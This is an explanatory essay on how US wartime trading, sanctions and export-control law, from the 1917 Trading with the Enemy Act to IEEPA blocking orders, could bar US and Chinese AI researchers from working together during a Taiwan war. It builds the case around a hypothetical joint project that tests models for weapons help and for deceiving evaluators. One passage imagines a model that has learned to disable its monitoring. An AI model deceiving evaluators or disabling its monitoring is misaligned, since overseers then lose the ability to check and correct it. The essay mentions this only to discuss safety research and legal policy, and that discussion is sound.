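# How Wartime Trading and Sanctions Law Could Bar Contact Between US and Chinese AI Researchers

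## Researcher contact and the three legal situations a Taiwan war could create

Three bodies of US law limit dealings with a foreign adversary. Trading-with-the-enemy law forbids unlicensed commerce and communication with an enemy in a declared war. Economic sanctions freeze the property of foreign persons and cut them off from US money and services. Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. China has its own sanctions and export controls, along with laws on espionage, state secrets and leaving the country. Legislators wrote most of this law with banks, traders and arms makers in mind, but it also applies to scientists. An email, a shared file, a co-written paper or a research grant can count as a regulated dealing. If the United States and China fought over Taiwan, these laws would determine which contacts between AI researchers in the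 two countries stayed legal.

### Who makes the rules

In the United States, the power starts with Congress, which regulates foreign commerce and alone can declare war. Congress seldom forbids a particular transaction itself, and instead passes a statute that lets the President do so under set conditions and may exempt some things. The President then signs an executive order, a written directive that binds the public only as far as a statute or the Constitution supports it. In the order, the President usually describes a threat, states the prohibition in broad terms and leaves the detail to a department.

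The Treasury and Commerce departments do most of that work. Treasury runs sanctions through the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and Commerce runs export controls on civilian and dual-use technology through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Both offices write regulations, the detailed rules that define, for example, what counts as a "service" to a sanctioned institute. Most federal agencies must first publish a draft for public comment, but OFAC and BIS can usually skip that step because their rules concern foreign affairs. A new restriction can therefore bind researchers on the day it is published.

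A license permits what the rules otherwise prohibit. OFAC publishes general licenses, which anyone who meets the terms may use without applying, and grants each specific license to one applicant for one activity. It can withdraw either kind.

Courts act last, after someone sues or a prosecutor brings a charge. A judge can strike down a regulation that exceeds its statute or violates the Constitution. But judges have tended to defer to the executive branch on national security, and a case can take years.

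If a US foundation wanted to send money to an institute in Beijing, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) would let the President prohibit the transfer after declaring a national emergency. The President could do this through an executive order blocking the institute or the ministry above it. Regulations from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) would determine which transfers the order covers, and a license could still allow this one.

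### Two lists that people confuse

A blocking list names people and organizations whose property US persons must freeze and with whom they may not deal. The main one is OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). The term "US person" covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, organizations formed under US law, and anyone in the United States. Some other sanctions lists carry a similar ban on dealing with the people they name but no duty to freeze their property, as the lawyers Wolfson and Utterback point out in a comparison of the lists.

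An export-control list is narrower. The Entity List, which BIS first published in February 1997, names foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs*, a listing imposes a license requirement on the export, reexport or in-country transfer of "specified items" to the listed party. Because the restriction applies only to those items, a US professor may talk to a listed institute, write a paper with it or pay it, as long as the dealing involves no transfer of controlled software or technology and no other rule forbids it.

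Sanction Law's *Game of Lists* (2025), a guide on a sanctions-law blog, reports that people who work in trade compliance often mix the two up. The confusion is understandable. Caltech's *Overview of BIS and OFAC Restricted Party Lists* groups the SDN List with three BIS lists under one heading, which makes sense for screening names but hides how much the consequences differ. The two systems also overlap, since BIS requires its own authorization for some shipments by non-US persons to certain SDNs. Not every OFAC list is a blocking list, either. Its separate list of Chinese military-industrial companies carries investment restrictions, according to Communications Daily.

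Researchers can misread a restriction as stricter or looser than it is. If BIS puts a Beijing institute on the Entity List and a US professor reads that as a blocking order, the professor will stop answering email and withdraw a joint paper, though the listing requires neither. Reading a restriction too loosely is more dangerous. If OFAC blocks the institute and the professor checks only whether the project's code needs an export license, the code may pass that check while the payment that goes with it breaks the law. Large institutions make such errors too. In March 2026 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, pointed authors to a sanctions database that was far too broad and took four days to correct the error, The Wire China reported.

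### The three legal situations

These rules change when the President signs an order, a department issues a rule or Congress passes a law, not automatically when fighting starts. A war over Taiwan could therefore leave researchers in any of three legal situations and move them from one to another within days.

Under *today's controls*, there is no general ban on contact with China. Export controls restrict particular technologies, uses and recipients, and the few emergency orders already aimed at China have narrow targets, such as investment in military-linked companies. A researcher can start by assuming that contact is legal, then check for rules that prohibit it. These controls could remain unchanged after a war began if Washington were slow to act. They could also tighten without a war. In May 2026, Congress was discussing a proposal to stop US research institutions from using federal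 money to work with certain Chinese entities, according to *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026).

*Undeclared war* means fighting in which the President has declared a national emergency but Congress has not declared war. The President could then use all of IEEPA's powers, including blocking sanctions, subject to the statute's exemptions. The effect on researchers would depend on the sanctions' targets. An order against a dozen weapons makers would not affect most laboratories, but one against the whole Chinese government could cover every state-run university and institute.

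*Declared war* requires a vote of Congress. It would bring into force the wartime bans of the Trading with the Enemy Act (the 1917 Act). Contact would no longer be allowed by default, because communicating with a person in enemy territory could itself require a license.

Of the two wartime cases, undeclared war is more likely. Congress last declared war in June 1942, and US forces have since fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration. Declared war still needs separate treatment because that is when the law restricts conversation most directly. Export controls would remain in force under an emergency order, and both could remain in force after a declaration of war.

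### The joint project

To compare the laws, it helps to apply each of them to the same facts. Imagine a researcher at a US university, a US citizen whose laboratory receives federal research money, and a partner who is a Chinese citizen at a research institute in Beijing. At the outset neither the partner nor the institute is on the SDN List or the Entity List. Together they test AI models for dangerous behavior, such as helping a user build a biological weapon or deceiving the people who evaluate them. The joint project consists of six acts:

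1. The two researchers talk by email and video.
2. They exchange unpublished code and test results.
3. They share the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.
4. They submit a joint paper to a conference that a US organization runs.
5. The US side pays the Beijing partner's computing costs out of a grant from a US foundation.
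6. They meet in person in Singapore.

Researchers from different parts of the world have in fact met in Singapore, at a scientific exchange that produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The paper argues for cooperating on safety advances that give little competitive edge and benefit everyone, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that testing models for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities can expose information that matters to national security. They consider shared protocols and methods for verifying what an AI developer has done better suited to cooperation between rivals. Yet some practitioners see weapons risks as a priority for talks between the two governments. The former US diplomat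 Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, asked seven former officials and six participants in private dialogues to rate twelve topics for their value and their chance of progress, and weapons risks from AI models had one of the highest combined scores. Thirteen people from one diplomat's network are thin evidence, but their ratings fit a general problem in which the findings most worth sharing may also be the ones a government most wants to withhold.

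### How much contact there is to lose

The United States and China form the largest pair in international AI research. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) attributes about 12.4 percent of international collaboration across five subfields to the two countries. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), reporting on a scan of 118,000 papers from early 2025 to early 2026, puts international work at 29.9 percent of the field. Multiplying the two figures suggests that something like one AI paper in 25 or 30 has authors in both countries. This is only a rough guide, because the samples differ and the first figure is based on pairs of authors.

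That share has been shrinking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million publications and describe collaboration peaking from 2017 to 2021, followed by a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. The Wire China reports that the US–Chinese partnership peaked in 2019 in Zhang's data. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers nearly 500,000 AI papers through 2021, shows that US papers became more likely to have Chinese co-authors, while China's rate of collaboration with the United States fell slightly after 2017. Growth in Chinese output may explain part of this difference. China's annual output across all the sciences almost doubled between 2018 and 2023, to 759,000 articles, according to Scientific American, so a falling share need not mean fewer joint papers.

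Scientists describe less collaboration than the publication counts show. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China of seeing "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and said colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Ren was describing personal observation, but the publication counts may lag behind current conditions because papers can appear a year or more after the contact that produced them. Either way, some researchers are already giving up contact that today's controls allow. If AlShebli, Memon and colleagues are right in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, losing that contact makes AI research less impactful.

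Many more researchers meet at conferences than write papers together. At NeurIPS in 2025, China overtook the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) examines where such researchers train and work. According to ifeng's summary of the study, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), nearly 60 percent of the 10,280 authors at NeurIPS 2025 took their first degree in China, and 41 percent now work there. Among those with a Chinese first degree, 69 percent work in China, up from 57 percent in 2022.

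These figures imply that nearly one author in five studied in China and now works elsewhere, often alongside Americans. The choice of law matters for these researchers because sanctions and export rules classify them differently. A Chinese citizen in a California laboratory is a US person under sanctions rules and must obey them like any colleague. Under export rules, the same scientist is a foreign national if they lack permanent residence, and showing them controlled source code can count as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

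Safety research is a smaller field. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for US AI safety researchers since 2017, in data that exclude the incomplete years 2023 and 2024. But most US safety papers have no foreign co-author. A project like the imagined one is therefore unusual, and cancelling a few partnerships could end much of the existing collaboration.

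Some contact on safety takes place in Track II talks, private dialogues where academics, former officials and company experts meet without speaking for their governments. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, counts twelve such dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have led one on AI and national security for seven years. A broader dialogue on the digital economy held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025 (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2025).

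Official talks have also resumed. China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two governments had held an AI dialogue within their trade negotiations in September 2026. During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the channel a direct way for each side to warn the other.

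A Taiwan crisis could close the official channel quickly. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island in 2022, and the Chinese military did not take a call from the US defense secretary during the 2023 spy-balloon incident. Private dialogues have lasted better. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits mutual interest for keeping its own talks going through periods of high tension. But none of those periods involved open fighting between the two countries or sanctions on the Chinese state as a whole.

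## Declared war: the Trading with the Enemy Act

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. Among the US laws that would apply to researchers in a war over Taiwan, only this act bans ordinary correspondence with people in China.

Even before the Trading with the Enemy Act, English and American courts treated all trade, communication and contact with an enemy as unlawful once war began, unless the government gave permission (Breitenbach 1980, *Trading with the Enemy*). In passing the Act in 1917, Congress added definitions, a licensing system and criminal penalties. Charles Warren, the assistant attorney general who drafted most of the bill, argued that stopping shipments of goods was no longer enough now that people could move large sums across the Atlantic by letter, cable or wireless.

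### When the bans start and stop

The Act applies to dealings with a nation "with which the United States is at war." Under its definitions, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, a war begins at midnight at the end of the day on which Congress declares war or declares that a state of war exists. The United States last declared war on June 5, 1942, against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*. Congress can act within hours, as it did on December 8, 1941, when Roosevelt asked for a declaration against Japan and signed it the same day.

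A vote to authorize military force, like the one against Iraq in 2002, does not by itself activate the Act. A Chinese declaration of war would not activate it either, because the definition refers only to Congress. But a Chinese declaration would make a US declaration more likely. Germany and Italy declared war first in December 1941, and Congress responded the same day with resolutions recognizing that a state of war existed.

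The bans can outlast the fighting by years. Under the Act, a war ends when the President proclaims that the two sides have exchanged ratifications of a peace treaty, or on an earlier date the President proclaims. Japan surrendered in 1945, but its peace treaty with the United States did not take effect until April 1952. After a ceasefire over Taiwan, it would therefore still be illegal to write to people in Beijing without a treaty, a proclamation or a license.

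### Who counts as an enemy

The Act defines "enemy" mainly by where a person lives. It covers individuals "of any nationality" who reside in the enemy nation's territory, so an American professor living in Beijing would be an enemy, and a colleague in California could not freely write to them. Territory includes places the enemy's forces occupy. If Chinese troops held Taipei, Taiwanese researchers living there would become enemies, even if the United States had entered the war to defend them.

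Citizenship alone does not make a Chinese citizen living in Singapore an enemy. But the definition also covers anyone outside the United States who is "doing business" in enemy territory, a phrase the Act does not define. A researcher in Singapore who consults for a Beijing company might count as an enemy.

Under the Act, a company is an enemy if it is incorporated in enemy territory, or if it is incorporated in any country other than the United States and does business in enemy territory. A US technology company's Chinese subsidiary would count as an enemy. Read literally, the definition would also cover Springer Nature and Elsevier, the European publishers of many scientific journals, as long as they kept selling in China. The government would probably license dealings with firms like these, but until it did, a US scientist who submitted a paper to one of their journals would risk violating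 the Act.

The Act also treats the enemy government as an enemy, along with its subdivisions, agencies, officers and agents, wherever they are. In the joint project, the Beijing institute and the partner are enemies by location, and the institute may also be one on this ground if the state runs it. The Act does not settle whether a professor on a state university's payroll is an "agent" of the government, which would matter for Chinese academics on sabbatical abroad.

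The President can widen the definition of "enemy" by proclamation to include citizens of the enemy nation "wherever resident," if the safety of the United States or success in the war requires it. President Wilson issued five such proclamations in 1918, each naming particular people and firms. A modern President could add a whole class, such as Chinese citizens who work on AI in Singapore or California. This power doesn't extend to US citizens, who can become enemies only through the other parts of the definition. Nearly identical rules apply to an "ally of enemy," though the President may suspend them, so contact with Russian researchers could become unlawful if Russia joined the war on China's side.

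### What the Act bans

The trade ban applies to anyone in the United States who deals with someone they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is an enemy. The Act defines "to trade" broadly. In the joint project, paying the partner's computing costs is trade, and so is performing "any contract, agreement, or obligation," which would include an ordinary research agreement between two universities. Exchanging unpublished code or model weights is probably trade too, because the definition covers the transfer or receipt of any form of property, and owners can protect both as trade secrets.

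The Act's definition of trade also includes "any form of business or commercial communication." Two academics with no sponsor or contract could argue that their emails are neither business nor commercial, but that argument is weaker if the project has a grant and a budget.

Whether the contact has a business purpose may not matter, because the Act separately bans communication with an enemy. Under the U.S. Code, no one may send, take or transmit out of the United States any letter, book, plan, picture, telegram, wireless message "or other form of communication" meant to reach an enemy, directly or indirectly. An email to Beijing is clearly covered, whatever its subject. So is an email to a friend in Singapore who forwards it to Beijing, because that is indirect delivery.

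The Act covers video calls almost as clearly. Congress could hardly have listed overseas calls in 1917, because commercial telephone service across the Atlantic did not begin until 1927. A defendant could argue that the list's closing words cover only things like those already listed, most of which are written or recorded. But the list includes wireless messages, and a court would probably find a video call similar enough because it also sends a signal out of the country to a particular person.

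This ban covers only what leaves the United States. Opening an email from Beijing would not violate it, but answering would. If unpublished code were attached, the trade ban could still apply, since trade includes receiving property. The courts' older rule was also strict about receiving property. In *The Rapid* (1814), which Breitenbach recounts, an American had bought goods in England before the War of 1812 and hired a ship to fetch them after it began. The Supreme Court upheld their seizure. A researcher who downloaded their own data from the Beijing institute's server after a declaration of war would be in a similar position.

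The joint paper would face legal problems long before publication. The US author could not send drafts or comments to the partner, and the conference's US organizers could not send the partner reviews or an acceptance letter. It is less clear whether the US author could post the finished paper on an open website. A paper written for the whole field is not "intended for" an enemy merely because people in China will read it, but posting results so that one known partner can get them looks like indirect delivery.

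The largest gap appears when the two researchers meet in Singapore. The partner would still be an enemy there, because a short trip does not change where a person resides. But the trade ban binds persons in the United States, and the communication ban covers what they send or carry out of the country. On a literal reading, neither ban covers a conversation in Singapore if both people brought nothing with them. Prosecutors could not rely on the older judge-made rule against all contact, because federal courts have held since 1812 that they cannot punish a crime Congress has not defined.

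Slides or notes that the researcher took to Singapore for the partner would violate the communication ban. An email sent to the partner from the hotel might too, if it passed through a university server in California. Another clause forbids carrying a letter or other "tangible form of communication" into or out of the United States outside the regular mail, whoever the recipient is. Read literally, that includes a notebook or USB drive in hand luggage.

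The Act also bars anyone without a license from transporting a citizen of the enemy nation into or out of the United States. An airline could not fly the Beijing partner to a conference in California. Because the ban depends on citizenship, the airline also could not fly a Chinese doctoral student from California to the meeting in Singapore, even though that student is not an enemy under the residence test.

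### Two exemptions that help less than they seem to

IEEPA exempts informational materials, such as publications and films, from the President's power, and the 1917 Act has a similar exemption. In the U.S. Code, however, the 1917 Act's exemption limits only "the authority granted to the President by this section," meaning section 5. The communication ban is in section 3, and Congress imposed it directly, without giving the President a choice. On the plain text, the exemption does not affect the communication ban, and mailing a published book to Beijing would still require a license. A defendant could argue that Congress wrote the exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to protect the flow of information, and that a court should interpret the older ban with that purpose in mind, but the exemption's placement in section 5 weighs against this argument.

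The other exemption, for people in the service of the US government or of any government other than the enemy's or its allies', appears in the clause on carrying letters across the border. The clause on communicating with an enemy applies to "any person", with no such exemption. So a scientist at a federal laboratory could carry documents home from Singapore but would still need permission to email someone in Beijing. Courts would be unlikely to apply the communication clause to diplomats doing their jobs, and the President can exempt officials by regulation. None of this would help the US researcher in the joint project, because a university professor with a federal grant is normally not in government service.

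### Licenses, censorship and penalties

The Act lets a person send a communication it otherwise bans if they first submit it to the President, or to an officer the President chooses, and obtain consent. On its own, this rule would require separate consent for each message. But section 5 lets the President issue licenses "special or general" to a class of persons and revoke them at any time. The President could therefore issue one license for all correspondence on AI safety, license only correspondence with named institutes, or license none. During the Second World War, Roosevelt delegated the licensing of trade to the Treasury.

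If the President has reasonable cause to believe that someone is about to violate the bans, the President may also order that person to postpone the act for up to 90 days while officials investigate. The delay could be as effective as a refusal if it made a paper miss a conference deadline.

The Act also lets the President censor mail, cable and radio traffic between the United States and any foreign country, and punishes the use of codes to hide a message's meaning from the censor. That would create problems for encrypted messaging. But the censorship power exists only "during the present war," which in 1917 meant the war with Germany. Congress evidently doubted that it could be reused, because in December 1941 it passed a new censorship clause in nearly the same words, which expired after the Second World War. A President who wanted to read everyone's international email during a war with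 China would need a new statute or some other legal authority. The ban on writing to an enemy is not limited to the 1917 war and would apply at once.

Willful violations carry a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, under section 4315 of the U.S. Code. "Willful" usually means the person knew the conduct was unlawful, so a researcher who had not heard about a declaration of war in the first day or two would have a defense. The Treasury can also impose civil fines on anyone who breaks a license, order or regulation issued under the Act. OFAC raised the maximum civil fine to $111,308 in January 2025. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that the maximum did not change in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented publication of the inflation figure needed to adjust it. The government can seize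 papers and equipment involved in a violation, and since 2024 it has had ten years to bring a case.

Researchers once had some protection from the civil fines. In 1992 Congress barred the Treasury from imposing them for "news gathering, research," or the transmission of information. Congress removed that protection in a 1996 law that tightened the embargo on Cuba.

### How the Act has treated science

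During the First World War the government used the Act mainly to take German science, especially chemistry. It licensed US firms to make Salvarsan, then the most effective treatment for syphilis, under a German patent. An official called the Alien Property Custodian was at first supposed to hold enemy property in trust until peace. Congress then allowed him to sell it, and a week before the armistice it extended his powers to patents. In April 1919 the Custodian, Francis Garvan, sold about 4,500 chemical patents for $250,000 to the Chemical Foundation, a new body of which he was also president. Some estimates put the patents' value as high as $8 million. The Supreme Court upheld the sale in 1926.

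The same could happen to the joint project. In time of war, section 5(b) lets the President take title to any property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. If the Beijing institute owned half the rights in a jointly written testing tool, a federal agency could take that half, become the US researcher's co-owner, and license its share to US companies.

During the Second World War the government also wanted new German research, so US agents bought journals in neutral cities such as Lisbon and Stockholm. The Custodian seized the copyrights and licensed Edwards Brothers, a Michigan printing firm, to photograph and reprint scientific books and periodicals, among them *Beilstein*, the standard reference work on organic chemistry. American chemists could read their German colleagues' work throughout the war, although they were not free to write to them. A similar arrangement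 would be easier now, since much Chinese AI research is on public websites and the Act's communication ban does not cover reading it.

The longest use of the Act against China came without a declared war. In December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, President Truman declared a national emergency, which was then enough to activate section 5(b). The Treasury prohibited all unlicensed transactions with China. Officials applied the rule to shrimp, tofu and postage stamps. They also stopped Williams College from bringing home a fourteenth-century Chinese painting it had lent to an exhibition in Canada.

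Because Congress had not declared war, the ban on communication never took effect. The 1917 Act did not stop an American scientist from writing to a colleague in Beijing in the 1950s and 1960s. The controls affected science by restricting transactions in money or property, such as a subscription to a Chinese journal, which involved both.

Courts accepted this. In 1955 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the *China Daily News*, a Chinese-language newspaper in New York, and its editor, Eugene Moy, over advertisements that told readers how to send money to China through banks there. Moy went to prison. In *Teague v. Regional Commissioner of Customs* (1968), the plaintiffs sued for the release of their Chinese and North Vietnamese publications, which customs officers had detained. The Treasury would license such imports if the publications were gifts or if the payment went into a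 blocked account in the United States. The appeals court upheld the system, reasoning that its purpose was to deny dollars to hostile governments and that any burden on reading was incidental.

The Supreme Court was stricter when the government targeted content itself. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which concerned a copy of the *Peking Review*, it struck down a postal law, separate from the 1917 Act, that made people ask in writing for delivery of "communist political propaganda." Neither case tested the Act's ban on communication in a declared war, and the argument about dollars that prevailed in *Teague* would not justify a ban on free email.

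The embargo ended by license on May 8, 1971, when the Treasury authorized most new transactions with China, according to the House Committee on International Relations' *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977). That same month, two American biologists, Arthur Galston and Ethan Signer, became the first US scientists to visit the People's Republic in decades.

### The 1977 amendment

By the 1970s presidents had used section 5(b) for purposes that had little to do with any enemy. Roosevelt used it to close the banks in 1933, before the law allowed its use in peacetime, and to regulate consumer credit in 1941. Lyndon Johnson used it to limit American investment abroad, and Richard Nixon's lawyers cited it in court to defend a tax on imports. The House committee concluded that the section had become "essentially an unlimited grant of authority," which a President could use for as long as any old emergency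 remained in force, as the Korean War emergency still did in 1977.

Congress responded with *Public Law 95-223* (1977), which limited section 5(b) to "the time of war" and created IEEPA for national emergencies. Section 5(b) remains broader than IEEPA in some respects. It lets the President regulate purely domestic transactions or seize private records, but only in wartime, and it contains a more general power to take title to foreign property. Embargoes already in force could continue if the President renewed them each year. President George W. Bush ended the one on North Korea in 2008, which left only the one on Cuba.

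It is unclear whether "the time of war" includes undeclared war. The House committee wrote that the phrase meant war declared by Congress, and that the rest of the Act had always applied only in declared war. But the Congressional Research Service reads the 1977 law as covering "declared or undeclared war." If the Service is right, a President could use the Act in a war over Taiwan without a vote of Congress.

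Old court decisions support both sides. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court held that the Civil War was legally a war from Lincoln's first blockade orders, months before Congress acted. But the Court of Claims, considering the 1798 naval conflict with France, asked why Congress would have needed to suspend trade with France by statute if a full state of war already existed, since war alone would have stopped all commerce.

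The House committee has the better argument on the communication ban. The Act defines the war as beginning on the day Congress declares it, and courts usually read criminal statutes narrowly. The argument that an undeclared war is enough is stronger for section 5(b), where the phrase "time of war" stands alone and the consequences are mostly financial. But the informational-materials exemption applies to that section, so a President who used it without a declaration could seize the Beijing institute's assets but could not use the section to stop a US researcher from mailing the institute a journal.

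### Should scientists be able to write to an enemy?

In *The Rapid*, Justice William Johnson defended the old rule by pointing to the "demoralizing effects" of letting individuals deal with the enemy. A more practical reason is that neither the sender nor a censor can always tell what a message reveals. In 1944 Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer, pleaded guilty to violating the wartime censorship law. Her letters to Argentina about broken dolls were really reports for Japan on damaged US warships.

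AI researchers can give away sensitive information by accident, even without using a code. For example, a table showing which requests a model refuses also shows which ones it answers. Bucknall and colleagues' warning about tests for chemical or biological capabilities would be more serious in wartime. A complete ban at least spares officials from judging thousands of technical messages, many of which they would not understand.

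The House committee made the opposing case in 1977, writing that even tight emergency controls should not completely isolate Americans from another country's people. It considered such isolation unwise foreign policy and thought a ban on exchanging printed matter could violate the First Amendment. But the committee was writing about emergencies short of war, and it did not change the wartime ban.

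The security argument is convincing for unreleased weights and for tests of weapons knowledge. It is much weaker for a warning that a widely used kind of model has learned to disable its monitoring, since an accident in either country could harm both. The older law had an exception for the "rights of humanity," which Breitenbach describes as allowing life-sustaining supplies to reach victims of war. The 1917 Act has no equivalent, so a researcher with an urgent safety warning would have to wait for an official to license it. A general license for a short list of such messages, drafted before a war, would avoid that delay and keep most of the ban's benefits.

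### Other laws that would matter in wartime

The *Alien Enemies Act* of 1798 lets the President detain and deport citizens of a hostile nation, including US permanent residents, who are in the United States, 14 or older, and not naturalized. It applies in a declared war, or when a foreign government attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" against US territory. The Act could matter more to Chinese researchers in US laboratories than any rule about email, because it depends on nationality, while the Trading with the Enemy Act depends mainly on residence. Enrico Fermi, an Italian citizen, was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942 and needed permission to travel between New York and Chicago while working on the first nuclear reactor.

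Recent cases have concerned the use of the Alien Enemies Act without a declared war. In March 2025, President Trump invoked it against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. The Supreme Court ruled that April that detainees must receive notice and a chance to challenge their removal. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Pumps The Brakes* (2025) recounts how the Court in May kept in place a block on deportations from northern Texas, which it had first imposed by emergency order while officials were loading detainees onto buses.

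The larger question of whether a gang's activities can count as an invasion remains open. ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026) reported that the full Fifth Circuit appeals court dismissed the leading case in August 2026 without deciding it. Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act* reported that the government had already deported the three plaintiffs under other authority. In the earliest of the cases, the full appeals court in Washington heard argument in September 2026 on whether a judge may resume a contempt inquiry into officials who let deportation flights continue. Kurtz (2026), in *Appeals Courts Slowly Awaken to Trump II Threat*, thought a majority of the judges seemed ready to allow it.

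A declaration of war on China would let the government use the Alien Enemies Act whether or not there had been an invasion. Courts would have little left to review, because the Supreme Court held in *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948) that they may not second-guess the President's judgment that an enemy alien is dangerous. A detainee could still argue that they were not a Chinese citizen or that the war had ended. In an undeclared war, the question of invasion would matter, and a Chinese attack on Guam would be a much stronger basis for using the Act than an attack on Taiwan alone.

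Treason is a far less likely charge. The Constitution defines it as levying war against the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort," and requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the government proved that the defendant had met two German saboteurs in public and talked and drank with them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the meetings, as proved, had given the enemy no aid. A conversation in Singapore about testing methods would be even harder to prosecute as treason. Handing model weights to a Chinese military laboratory could count as aid, but prosecutors would also have to prove an intent to betray. Governments have generally treated illegal trade as a lesser offense, and Breitenbach found that the Union brought no treason charges over it during the Civil War.

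The Logan Act of 1799 is more relevant to private dialogues than to laboratories. It prohibits US citizens from corresponding with a foreign government or its agents, without US government authority, in order to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US measures. Violations carry up to three years in prison. The Act applies in peace and war, and to citizens anywhere in the world, so holding a meeting in Singapore would not avoid it.

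Sharing test results with the Beijing partner would not normally violate the Logan Act, because the purpose is research. A former US official who used a Track II meeting to urge Chinese officials to accept a wartime agreement on military AI would come much closer to violating it. But prosecutors have obtained only two indictments in more than two centuries, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. In 1964 a federal judge in New York suggested that the law might be too vague to be constitutional. Its main effect in a war would probably be that lawyers would advise dialogue organizers to get written approval from the State Department before anyone traveled.

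## War without a declaration: emergency powers and blocking sanctions

The 1917 Act's bans require a vote of Congress, but the President can use IEEPA alone, within hours and before any fighting begins. That is the main reason to expect IEEPA to be used first in a war over Taiwan. Presidents have declared dozens of emergencies under the statute since 1977, over threats ranging from Iran to drug cartels. IEEPA restrictions are also easier to adjust. A declaration of war would cut off ordinary correspondence with everyone in China at once. An emergency order can start with a few banks or weapons makers, expand if the fighting gets worse, and give the President a concession to offer in ceasefire talks.

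### From emergency to frozen property

Before using the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A new threat requires a new declaration. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would easily qualify, and a blockade probably would too. The President must consult Congress "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately, but does not need its approval. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, which the President can veto.

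The President then signs an executive order that defines whom the Treasury may block, such as anyone who gives material support to the Chinese military. The order may already exist when the crisis comes. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the Treasury blocked the Russian bank VTB under an order that President Biden had signed ten months earlier.

To block an institute, OFAC compiles evidence that the institute meets the order's criteria, then adds it to the SDN List. It gives no warning, because the institute could use the time to move its money. The institute can ask OFAC to remove it, or it can sue in a US court, where the government may show the judge classified evidence that the institute never sees. Challenges to such lists occasionally succeed. In March 2021 a federal judge halted an investment ban on the phone maker Xiaomi because the Pentagon's evidence of military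 ties, which included the company's spending on 5G and AI, was too weak. A judge would probably be more reluctant to do that during a war.

Once OFAC has listed the institute, any US person holding its property must freeze it, and must report it to OFAC within ten business days. The institute still owns the property, but nobody may move or use it without a license. OFAC's rules define property to include contracts, patents and "services of any nature whatsoever". If a US foundation then wired grant money to the institute, its bank would have to hold the payment in a blocked account instead of sending it back, and the foundation would need a license to recover the money.

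### Funds, goods and services

Blocking orders normally forbid US persons to provide "funds, goods, or services" to a blocked person or for that person's benefit, or to receive them from one. Funds include grants and cryptocurrency. Paying a cloud company in Singapore for computing time that a blocked institute uses would also count, because the institute benefits. Goods are physical things such as chips and laboratory equipment.

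"Services" is the broadest of the three terms. In *United States v. Banki* (2012), which concerned money transfers to Iran, a federal appeals court in New York held that a service need not involve a fee. Later judges have read the word to cover useful human effort, paid or unpaid. Fixing a bug in the institute's code would be a service, and so would running its experiments on a US university's computers. The US laboratory would be receiving a service if the institute's staff labeled data for it.

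Some orders also ban facilitation, which means helping a foreign person do something that would be illegal for an American. The 2016 order on North Korea, for example, bars US persons from approving, financing, facilitating or guaranteeing such a transaction. Under a similar order on China, a US professor could not ask a colleague in Toronto to send the code instead, and a dean in Boston could not approve the project for a separately incorporated overseas campus. Orders that only block named persons often have no facilitation clause, but they usually ban evasion and conspiracy, which would cover the request to Toronto.

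Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company that is on no sanctions list is still blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly. Two blocked state funds with 25 percent each would be enough. Because the rule is based on ownership rather than control, US partners could still work with an AI start-up in which a blocked fund held 49 percent and chose the directors, unless OFAC listed the start-up separately.

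### A minister, a ministry, a university or the whole state

If OFAC blocked only the minister of education, US universities could still deal with the ministry and with Chinese universities. They could not give the minister anything of value or sign an agreement that the minister also signed.

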